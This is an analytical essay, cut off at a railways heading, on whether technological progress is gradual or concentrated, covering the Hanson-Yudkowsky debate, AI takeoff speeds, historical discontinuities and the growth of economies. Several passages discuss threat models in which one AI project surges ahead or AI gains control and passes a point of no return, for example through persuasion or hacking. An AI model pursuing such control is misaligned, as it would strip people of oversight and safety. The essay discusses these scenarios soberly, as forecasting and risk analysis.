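# Does technological progress come gradually from a whole economy, or suddenly from one isolated player?

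## The question and the economics needed to follow it

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. Most economists attribute lasting growth to technological progress, meaning new tools, methods and ideas that let the same people and machines produce more. They hold that this progress comes from a great many firms, researchers and users who build on one another's work. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect an exception. An AI good enough at AI research could help produce a better AI, which could help produce a better one still, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this ran fast enough inside a single project, that project might leave the rest of the world behind. Whether it could depends partly on computing and partly on how economies grow.

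### The UberTool business plan

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University put the question in the form of a business plan, in a blog post that is now the first chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013). Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Chains of aid can form loops. For example, engineers use computers to design chips, and the chips go into better computers. When the loop is short and the aid strong, the whole set of tools can improve quickly for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon end. Hanson counts no more than three in human history with effects large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

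Hanson imagines a company called UberTool Corp asking a venture capitalist for millions of dollars. It has chosen a set of tools that can each be used to improve the others, and it plans to spend the money on a burst of rapid mutual improvement. It may sell some minor patents along the way, but it will keep its main improvements for its own team of toolmakers. It does not plan to stop until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

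In theory, even a tiny chance of success could justify a large investment. If a successful UberTool were worth $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world now produces in a year, a one-in-a-million chance of owning it would be worth $100 million. This ignores the trouble a shareholder might have collecting from a company more powerful than any court. The investor therefore has to tell a one-in-a-million plan from a one-in-a-billion plan, and the size of the prize doesn't help with that.

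The investor would want evidence that the loop keeps producing sizable gains. If the first round of improvement makes the team 10% more productive and each later round brings half the gain of the one before, the team's productivity levels off about 21% above where it started. If every round raises productivity by another 10%, the team is nearly seven times as productive after twenty rounds. The investor would also want evidence that a closed team can do without outsiders' improvements, since UberTool gives those up when it withholds its own.

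On this second point, Hanson cited the case of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers as a rapidly improving set of tools for people who build tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that did so for years, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He never suggested that his team would take over the world, but if early insight into a self-improving technology were enough to get far ahead of everyone else, his team was well placed to do so. Instead, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. One failure cannot settle the matter, and people using Engelbart's tools still did nearly all of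 the thinking.

Hanson's opponent in the debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed a different test for the investor, which was whether UberTool was working on something comparable to the first animal brains or human brains. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan would not act that way.

Investors now see pitches roughly like this. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company of the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, calls itself a "straight-shot" laboratory and promises on its website "one goal and one product", with no distraction from product cycles. In July, Cristian Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that the chipmaker had taken a substantial stake while SSI still had no product. By late August, SSI had raised $7 billion and might be about to show a product,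 according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Another company, Recursive, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion to build AI that improves AI, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*.

Both resemble UberTool in ambition but are less isolated. Recursive's founder, Richard Socher, promises consumer products within a matter of quarters, according to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*. About two-thirds of the money Recursive raised goes to Amazon for computing, as Dina reported in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (2026). A third start-up, Mirendil, has the opposite plan to UberTool's. It raised $200 million to sell self-improving AI research to everyone, as Dina described in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (2026).

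These sums also don't show that investors expect a takeover. A chance of about 1 in 20,000 of winning a $100 trillion prize would justify Recursive's whole valuation even if the company had no other way to make money, and it plainly has others.

### Two claims inside one view

The economist's doubts about UberTool rest on two separate claims. The first is that progress is gradual, so next year's technology is a modest improvement on this year's. The second is that progress is spread across many actors, none of whom gets far ahead, because they trade with and copy one another. Knowledge spillovers, the benefits that others get from an innovation without paying for it, are a large part of why leads tend to shrink.

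Either claim can hold without the other, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Spread across many actors | Concentrated in one actor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Industrialisation, in which many inventors went from gears to steam engines to railways over decades | ASML's slow climb to become the sole seller of extreme-ultraviolet machines for printing chips |
| Sudden | Hanson's own forecast of a world economy that shifts within a few years to doubling every week to month | UberTool, or the atomic bomb in the four years when only the United States had it |

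Writers on AI use "local takeoff" to mean very fast growth in capability inside one project while the rest of the world stays near its old pace. In a global takeoff, many firms and countries share the very fast growth. The atomic bomb is an imperfect example of a local takeoff. Explosive power jumped, but economic output did not rise comparably, so whether the change was sudden depends on what one measures.

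Accounts of the debate often merge the claim about pace with the claim about concentration. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the practical stakes. If change is slow, people will see it coming, governments will have time to act, and many competing parties will shape the outcome. If it is fast, there will be little warning, and whoever has the first powerful AI will control what happens. But the amount of warning depends on pace, while the number of parties in control depends on concentration. A sudden advance shared by a hundred firms would give little warning and leave nobody in charge. The summary omits this combination, which is arguably an awkward one for policy.

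The causes differ too, although they overlap. Hanson and Yudkowsky together listed many conditions that let the best competitor pull far ahead of the others. Success concentrates when earlier wins make later wins easier, and spreads when competitors can see one another's work, share technical standards or buy inputs from each other. Most of these conditions have little bearing on how fast the whole field moves, but one, which Hanson calls lumpy design, bears on both claims. A design is lumpy when its quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Lumpiness makes progress jerkier and gives a large, sudden gain to whoever makes the crucial choice first. Evidence of lumpiness should therefore make a local takeoff seem likelier for both reasons, whereas evidence of a fast-moving field should not by itself lead anyone to expect a single winner.

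### What the two sides disagreed about in 2008

The UberTool post opened an exchange that ran on blogs through late 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the collection five years later. Hanson said at the start that he and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal, including that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk and would more likely than not appear within a century. They differed modestly over how it would arrive. Hanson expected emulations, software copies of particular human brains, to come first, while Yudkowsky put more weight on AI that programmers write directly.

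Hanson wrote that his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the chance that "a single hand-coded version" would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky argued mainly from the feedback that begins when a mind can redesign itself. Hanson relied on ideas from the study of economic growth, which had already helped to explain many other innovations.

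Both figures come from Hanson, who was guessing at Yudkowsky's. They are probabilities of a very specific event, a sudden change in a single system that involves hand-written code, and we can infer little about any one of those conditions from a low probability of all three together. Hanson gave sudden change fairly good odds. He had argued that the world economy has passed through a few growth modes, long periods of roughly steady growth with abrupt shifts between them, and that another shift might be due. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson gave failure a probability of between a quarter and a half, which leaves at least even odds that the pattern continues.

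The Astral Codex Ten post is somewhat misleading when it presents Hanson as expecting gradual change over decades or centuries. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether progress would be concentrated in one player. The detail about hand-written code is now outdated, because today's leading systems learn from data rather than following programmers' rules or emulating brains, but the rest of the disagreement is still relevant.

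The later form of the question is more exact about pace. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took up the gradualist side in 2018, predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to the same post, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He has since become more worried about the near future. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *AI #194* as seeing a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", though that is a statement about control rather than a forecast of economic growth.

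### Growth rates, doubling times and productivity

Christiano's prediction uses doubling times, the usual unit in this literature. A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at a given rate of growth. If the yearly growth rate is *g*, written as a fraction, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

For small growth rates, a quicker way to estimate the doubling time is to divide 70 by the percentage. At 2% a year, 70 ÷ 2 gives 35 years. The shortcut is inaccurate at high rates. At 100% a year it gives 0.7 years, but the true answer is one year.

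| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 20 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.5 |
| 3.1% | 23 years | 1.8 |
| 9% | 8 years | about 5.7 |
| 19% | 4 years | about 32 |
| 41% | 2 years | about 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 year | about 1 million |

The 3.1% row shows current growth, using the International Monetary Fund's forecast for the world in 2026, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The forecast for the United States is 2.3%, which would double its economy in about 30 years. Even Christiano's "gradual" path includes four years of growth averaging 19%, about six times the current world rate, which most economists would find astonishing.

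Output can grow for more than one reason. A country may add workers, or it may add capital, the economist's word for machines, buildings and other equipment. What remains after subtracting the contribution of both is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In the standard calculation

productivity growth = output growth − *α* × capital growth − (1 − *α*) × labour growth

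where *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point and labour for about 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 points for productivity. Economists read that remainder as a rough sign of technological progress. It is rough because errors in measuring the other terms end up in it as well.

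The distinction matters for AI because a wave of data-centre construction raises output and capital together, but can do so without raising productivity. UberTool instead promised an enormous rise in productivity within one firm. Whether such a rise would show in the figures for a whole economy depends on how much of the economy the firm supplies.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A single growth rate describes a moment. Over longer periods the question is whether the rate itself changes, and three simple patterns cover most of what the debate needs. In linear growth a quantity gains the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls as it gets bigger. In exponential growth it gains the same percentage each year. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises with the level already reached. Here are three quantities that all start out growing at 2% a year:

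| Pattern | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 400 years |
| Exponential | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
| Hyperbolic | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |

Each hyperbolic doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds 50 years. The formula therefore goes to infinity at a finite date, which an exponential curve never does, however steep it gets.

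The best-known worked case has just reached its date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so that a larger population might grow faster per head than a small one. In symbols, with *N* for population,

d*N*/d*t* = *a* × *N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

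where *a* and *k* are constants to find from the data. The best fit had *k* very close to 1, which makes the yearly increase proportional to the square of the population. The solution is then very nearly

*N* = 179 billion ÷ (years left until late 2026)

and the typical error over two thousand years of data was about 7%. The fitted date for infinity was 13 November 2026. *Time* magazine explained when the article appeared that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to make a point.

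The formula beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and actual population began to fall behind it only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). For 2020 it gives about 27 billion people, but the actual number was just under 8 billion. It missed because birth rates fell, so more people no longer meant faster growth per head. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), dates the peak growth rate to the early 1960s, just after the article was published.

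In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examines population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds slow exponential growth at first, doubling roughly every 2,000 years, then a gradual acceleration, and hyperbolic growth only from about 1700. So a curve that had fit well for many centuries could still fail when the cause of growth changed. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts by extending a trend, whether steady 2% growth or an explosion.

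Hyperbolic growth also makes "sudden" harder to define. Von Foerster's curve is smooth, since the same equation holds throughout, but someone who lived through its last few years would have seen the population double within a year, and then within months. Anyone counting sudden advances therefore has to choose first which trend to measure them against.

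## What counts as a sudden break, and how often single technologies have made one

People who argue about sudden progress often have different changes in mind. Some mean a jump in a technology's performance, as when a new bomb releases thousands of times more energy per kilogram than older ones. Others mean a jump in economic output, after which growth returns to its old rate. Still others mean a lasting rise in the growth rate, which may begin without a jump.

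A lasting rise in an economy's growth rate eventually matters more than a one-time jump in its output. If an economy growing at 2% a year suddenly produces an extra 10%, it gains about five years of ordinary growth and stays 10% ahead of its old path. If its growth rate rises to 4% instead, it takes about five years to get 10% ahead, but after 35 years it is nearly twice as large as it would have been. Hanson's shifts between growth modes are changes in the growth rate, whereas UberTool planned for a jump in performance.

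There are two working tests for whether a change is sudden. The research group AI Impacts counts how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive at once, a test that works for almost anything with a historical record. The other test comes from Christiano's prediction about doubling times and applies only to world output.

### Counting years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as progress that arrives long before the earlier trend would have produced it, and measures its size by how many years early it is. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new device now raises it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

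AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents. It ignores those under ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if researchers judge, without a statistical test, that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers usually extended each record as a straight line or an exponential curve and did not search for curves that fit better. They subtract the time since the last record, so a century's worth of progress after a century of stagnation does not count.

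Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes it easy to compare fields as different as bridges and explosives, but a fast-moving field needs a much larger jump to reach the same number of years. A ten-year discontinuity is a jump of about 22% for a quantity that grows at 2% a year, but about a thousandfold for one that doubles every year. In the second case, a tenfold jump is worth only a little over three years.

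Neither of the two AI cases that AI Impacts examined counts as a discontinuity, which requires a jump of at least ten years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend that was itself only two years long. Chess programs never got ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018, although one in 2008 was four years ahead. Even so, four years of progress at once could matter a great deal in a race between laboratories.

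### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 technological trends (38 in the final tally). Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities in at least one trend. Another five produced robust discontinuities equal to 10 to 100 years of progress, and 48 more departed from trends that were too noisy or sparse for the departure to be remarkable.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
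|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 metres | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
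| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of the longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of mass | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

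Four of the ten concern speed across the Atlantic, and the ocean's width explains much of this. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly what a record-breaking liner averaged in 1909. With enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes kept getting faster over the next sixteen years, but none could cross the ocean without stopping until Alcock and Brown's flight in 1919. The record then reflected all of those gains in speed at once. A technology that improves steadily can therefore cause a jump in any measure it cannot affect until it passes some threshold.

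The missile is a purer case. It flies without power for most of its journey, so it has to start out very fast to reach the other side. By Grace's rough calculation, even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for planes and ships. Someone who followed rocket speeds could have forecast the 1957 jump, though it would have astonished anyone who followed only the record crossings. A post from the same project, *description vs simulated prediction*, distinguishes how progress happened from how well people could have predicted it.

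How far a technology jumps ahead of trend depends on the trend assumed. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead if growth in ship size is treated as exponential. But the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The ship was also a commercial failure that never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years.

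A jump need not lead to faster growth. After the Egyptian pyramids, people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years. But after the superconductor of 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Printing also sped up book production in Western Europe, which went from doubling every 104 years to every 43, though without a jump that stands out from others in nearby centuries. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress soon.

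Some famous inventions are missing from the list. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, which had begun their steepest fall slightly before the drug was widely used. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are very doubtful.

Jumps also seem to become rarer as a measure gets closer to what people want from a technology. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per measure across 16 product features, such as the size of a ship, and 0.3 across six measures of product performance, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day. It found none in three measures that approximated overall value after costs, although the data on those were poor.

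The Paris Gun suggests why. Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, so it accepted a small payload, poor accuracy and a barrel that needed frequent replacement. An engineer who can sacrifice everything else can often push one feature a long way, but a buyer who cares about the whole product gets a smaller improvement. This fits the economist's expectation of gradual progress quite well, though a single feature can sometimes decide a war.

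### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of sudden progress. Gunpowder, around the year 800, had about half the energy per kilogram of TNT, and the strongest chemical explosive of 1942 had about twice as much as TNT. That is two doublings in 1,142 years, or one every 571 years. The bomb that fell on Nagasaki released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 times TNT takes a little over 11 more doublings, or about 6,400 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

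A straight line through the same two points would make the jump more than three million years. The exact size therefore means little, but the jump is large under any reasonable extension of the old trend.

The jump disappears when progress is measured by cost. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, pointed out that energy per dollar may be the better measure if the aim was a cheap explosion rather than a light bomb. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $335 million to make and had the force of some 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 a ton. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs that existed by 1946 raises this to about $111,000 a ton. The comparison probably favors TNT, because the TNT figure covers only the explosive and not the rest of a conventional bomb, but it still shows no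 sign of a sudden improvement.

Other measures give different answers. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* roughly estimates that killing people with atomic bombs cost about as much as killing them with firebombs during the war, even including development costs, and about a tenth as much by 1950. A commenter there objected to measuring by cost at all and proposed measuring the time needed per target. By that standard the change was again abrupt, because firebombing a city took a campaign, whereas one plane with an atomic bomb could destroy it in a single mission.

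Which of these measures is right depends on the purpose. Energy per kilogram mattered to a general with a limited number of planes, and cost mattered to a treasury. Anyone who cites the bomb as a precedent for AI should say which measure of AI they expect to jump and why it would matter.

### Why there is no clean base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. On average, such jumps supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend. AI Impacts describes the 32% as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends have them. The group was looking for jumps when it chose its cases. It collected around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, partly by offering a bounty for them, and pursued those for which it could find data, so the 32% is not the chance that a new technology will jump.

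A later review on the forum LessWrong tried to avoid this bias. Its author took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 (24%) looked like large discontinuities. The author guessed that a third of those twelve, or 4 of the 50 (8%), would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

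This sample is broader, but Wikipedia's editors presumably list the inventions that turned out to matter and leave out thousands that improved things slightly. The verdicts also rest on one reviewer's reading instead of measured trends, and the reviewer admitted that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them.

The two percentages also measure different things. A technology like aviation has dozens of possible measures, such as speed, range and cost per passenger, and the chance that at least one of them jumped is higher than the chance for any particular one. Neither percentage measures how soon to expect a jump. In AI Impacts' data, large robust discontinuities occurred about once per thousand years of record, but some of the records go back to antiquity, when little happened for centuries. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 30% that AI will have a large robust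 discontinuity at some point, but conceded that the number had no principled derivation. Large jumps seem to be uncommon but not extremely rare, and a more exact estimate would be hard to defend.

Another forum member doubted that the exercise was useful at all, arguing that with enough archives and hindsight, one can make almost any development look continuous. To this critic, what matters is whether the development was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. The critic asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. This is a fair objection to any study that looks only at the leading edge of a technology, because steady progress in one place can be a shock somewhere else if nobody there has been able to watch or copy it.

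### Lumpiness in citations and locomotives

Hanson asks a related question about how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he offered two kinds of evidence that the share is modest. Most academic papers get few citations, and the most cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of the total, a pattern he said looks much the same in every field. He also recalled that in a series tracking the best locomotive of its day, going back to about 1800, the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the improvement. He thinks this is typical of innovation in general.

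The locomotive series would be good evidence, but Hanson was speaking from memory and named no source. Citations measure how much attention researchers give one another's work, which may not match how much each paper improved anything. Citation patterns also look the same across fields, so if some fields really are lumpier than others, we cannot use citations to learn whether AI is one of them. Grace's 14% supports Hanson's view somewhat better, because it comes from trends that people had picked for their jumps, and even in those trends most progress came in smaller steps.

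In the same conversation, Hanson argued from the smoothness of progress that human-level AI was at least a century away. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, was a lump, but said it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computer science. Forecasts have since become much shorter, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power now centre on the 2030s. Hanson could still be right that progress is smooth, because many small steps can add up to very fast progress if they come quickly. His long forecast also depended on his belief that AI still had a long way to go.

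### Christiano's four-year test

Christiano's test uses a single measure, world output, which avoids having to choose among hundreds. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. Some hypothetical growth paths show that the test is stricter than it looks.

| Growth in successive years | Largest four-year gain before the first doubling year | Verdict |
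|---|---|---|
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 100% | 1.13 times | Fast |
| 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 100% | 1.7 times | Fast |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 60%, 100% | 2.9 times | Slow |

The path in the second row counts as fast, even though growth rises every year and people would surely have noticed by the fourth year. But a hyperbola whose doubling time keeps halving always counts as slow, because it has a four-year doubling and then a two-year doubling before a one-year doubling.

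The same ratio works at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, used this ratio to look for precedents for a fast takeoff. He checked whether world output had ever doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found only two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for such early dates are very sparse, so a fast takeoff would be either unprecedented or nearly so.

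*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that a technology can improve smoothly and still fail the test, because it may be too small a part of the economy to show up in output until late. A reply by the test's author gives a simple model. Suppose AI can do everything people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was only 1/81 of human output, so the total was about 1.01 times human output. The rise from 1.01 to 2 is just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

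If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only half of human output. In the four years before that, the total rises from 1 to 1.5, which is less than a doubling, so the takeoff is fast. In both cases, AI output follows a smooth exponential curve without a jump.

The reply's author had raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%, with almost all of that probability on paths close to the boundary between fast and slow. Their estimate for a truly abrupt change had fallen below 10%. The author also thought the same events might count as fast by one reasonable measure of output and slow by another, depending on how one values AI research compared with other work.

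### Whether output is the right thing to measure

Kokotajlo has a more basic objection, which is that economic output is only loosely connected to what people are worried about. In his view, what matters about AI is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from it. AI would cause both faster growth and a loss of control, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time to appear once AI has them. An AI that is good at persuasion or hacking might do irreversible damage before anyone has used AI to rebuild factories. Growth could also come first, and Kokotajlo does not claim to know the order.

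He offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was more or less on its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. The example shows that control of the world can change hands without a rise in global growth. It is a weaker precedent for a sudden change, because the conquests took about two centuries.

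In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected economic growth of about 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds, with no period of explosive growth beforehand. He thinks world output tends to return to its trend after most disturbances, and that regulation and slow adoption will keep AI from changing it much. For example, if AI can already design a vaccine in a day, designing one in an hour gains almost nothing, because approval takes up the rest of the time. An AI able to build its own advanced technology would not have to wait for approval or adoption.

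Much of that reasoning is close to what economists say when they predict modest effects from AI. Yudkowsky adds a system that can get around the obstacles, and the scenario depends on whether such a system is possible. He also denies that smooth technical progress would make the scenario less likely. After any breakthrough, he says, people can find an earlier system that nearly worked. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but of little practical use. This is a good reply to anyone who infers gradual effects from gradual inputs. It also makes the forecast hard to test in advance, since one would see years of ordinary growth whether Yudkowsky was right or AI was just not very important.

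According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, partly because companies can bring AI products to market much faster than earlier inventions. The output test can settle this part of the disagreement. If world output doubles in four years while people are still running the economy, Yudkowsky was wrong to expect ordinary growth until the end, and governments will have had several years of obvious warning. If output doubles within one year without an earlier four-year doubling, Christiano's forecast was wrong. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that in Yudkowsky's scenario, the test would probably still work if someone could put a dollar value on what the machines build after humanity is gone.

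The test can't do much to distinguish the two forecasts while growth stays near 3% a year, or about 13% over four years, because that rate fits both. It may also lag well behind the technology. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that gap comes from the wording of the questions, but much of it may reflect an expectation of slow adoption. Because the test measures total world output, it would also count a doubling that came from a single company the same as one that came from thousands.

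## Whether growth of the whole economy has ever jumped

### American income since 1870

The best evidence that economies grow gradually is American income per person, which has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply it nearly twentyfold. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) compares this record with the inventions of the same period. In the 1870s Thomas Edison had barely begun to experiment with electric lighting. Electrified factories, internal combustion engines, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet followed, and some inventions of the period also made research easier by giving scientists better instruments. A chart of income per person over the period clearly shows the Great Depression but no obvious jump from any of these inventions.

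*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted if told that computing power was about to become 100 million times cheaper. Many sensible people would have expected growth to depart from its trend, but it stayed near 2%.

In a set of lecture slides, Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, so that the economy needed all of them just to stay at 2%. Steady growth is as consistent with this explanation as with the one in which no single invention matters much. AI might then be the next invention that holds growth at 2% for a while, although Jones thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will raise the rate.

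The record also covers only income per person in one rich country. The economist David Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) he uses this to question whether a growing population can explain the steady trend. Because of this fall, total American output, the kind of measure Christiano's test uses, has grown less steadily than income per person. The series also starts around 1870, too late to show whether growth jumped when industry first appeared.

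### How sudden the Industrial Revolution was

Historians used to describe the start of industrial growth as a sudden event. Walt Rostow, in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), called it a "take-off" and dated Britain's to the two decades after 1783. He said that in a take-off, investment rises from about 5% of national income to more than 10%. Two years later Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates that seemed to fit this account. In their estimates, British income per head did not grow before 1780, then grew by more than 1% a year.

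In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised this picture to show much more gradual growth. Older estimates had overstated growth partly because they gave too much weight to cotton, whose output rose spectacularly from a very small base. If cotton is 5% of industry and grows tenfold while everything else grows by half, industry as a whole nearly doubles. If a statistician mistakenly gives cotton a weight of 20%, industry appears to more than triple. Crafts and Harley gave cotton a weight closer to its size at the time, and Crafts's estimates of national income were far below the older ones.

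| Period | Yearly growth of British income per head, Deane and Cole (1962) | The same, Crafts (1985) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | −0.04% | 0.01% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.08% | 0.35% |
| 1801–1831 | 1.61% | 0.52% |

Income per head would double in about 43 years at Deane and Cole's rate for the last period, and in more than 130 at Crafts's. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that national averages can hide a revolution in particular industries and regions. This was true of cotton, which was revolutionary but too small to make the whole economy jump.

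More recent work moves the beginning of growth further back. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity over such a long period. After the Black Death, fewer workers farmed the same amount of land, so each could earn more even though farming methods had not improved. After separating this effect from real improvement, the economists found no productivity growth before 1600, then 2% per decade until 1800, and 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860.

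Productivity growth more than doubled around 1800, from 2% per decade to 5%. At 2%, productivity takes about 350 years to double, and at 5% it takes about 140, so someone who lived through the change would have needed very good statistics to notice it. The exact figures are uncertain. In a 2023 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues put growth at 3% per decade from 1600 and 6% from 1770, so both the size and the date of the increase changed between versions.

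Productivity was also not the main reason output grew faster during the Industrial Revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the increase to the falling importance of land. Adding people to a fixed amount of farmland soon yields very little extra output, but a growing town can add workshops along with workers.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds steps at similar dates. It argues that productivity growth is roughly linear, not exponential, and that the yearly gain has increased only rarely, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) adds that professional forecasts also fit the linear pattern better than the exponential one. If these papers are right, percentage growth declines between steps and needs another step to rise again, which is close to Charles Jones's worry about great inventions.

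### What the railways were worth

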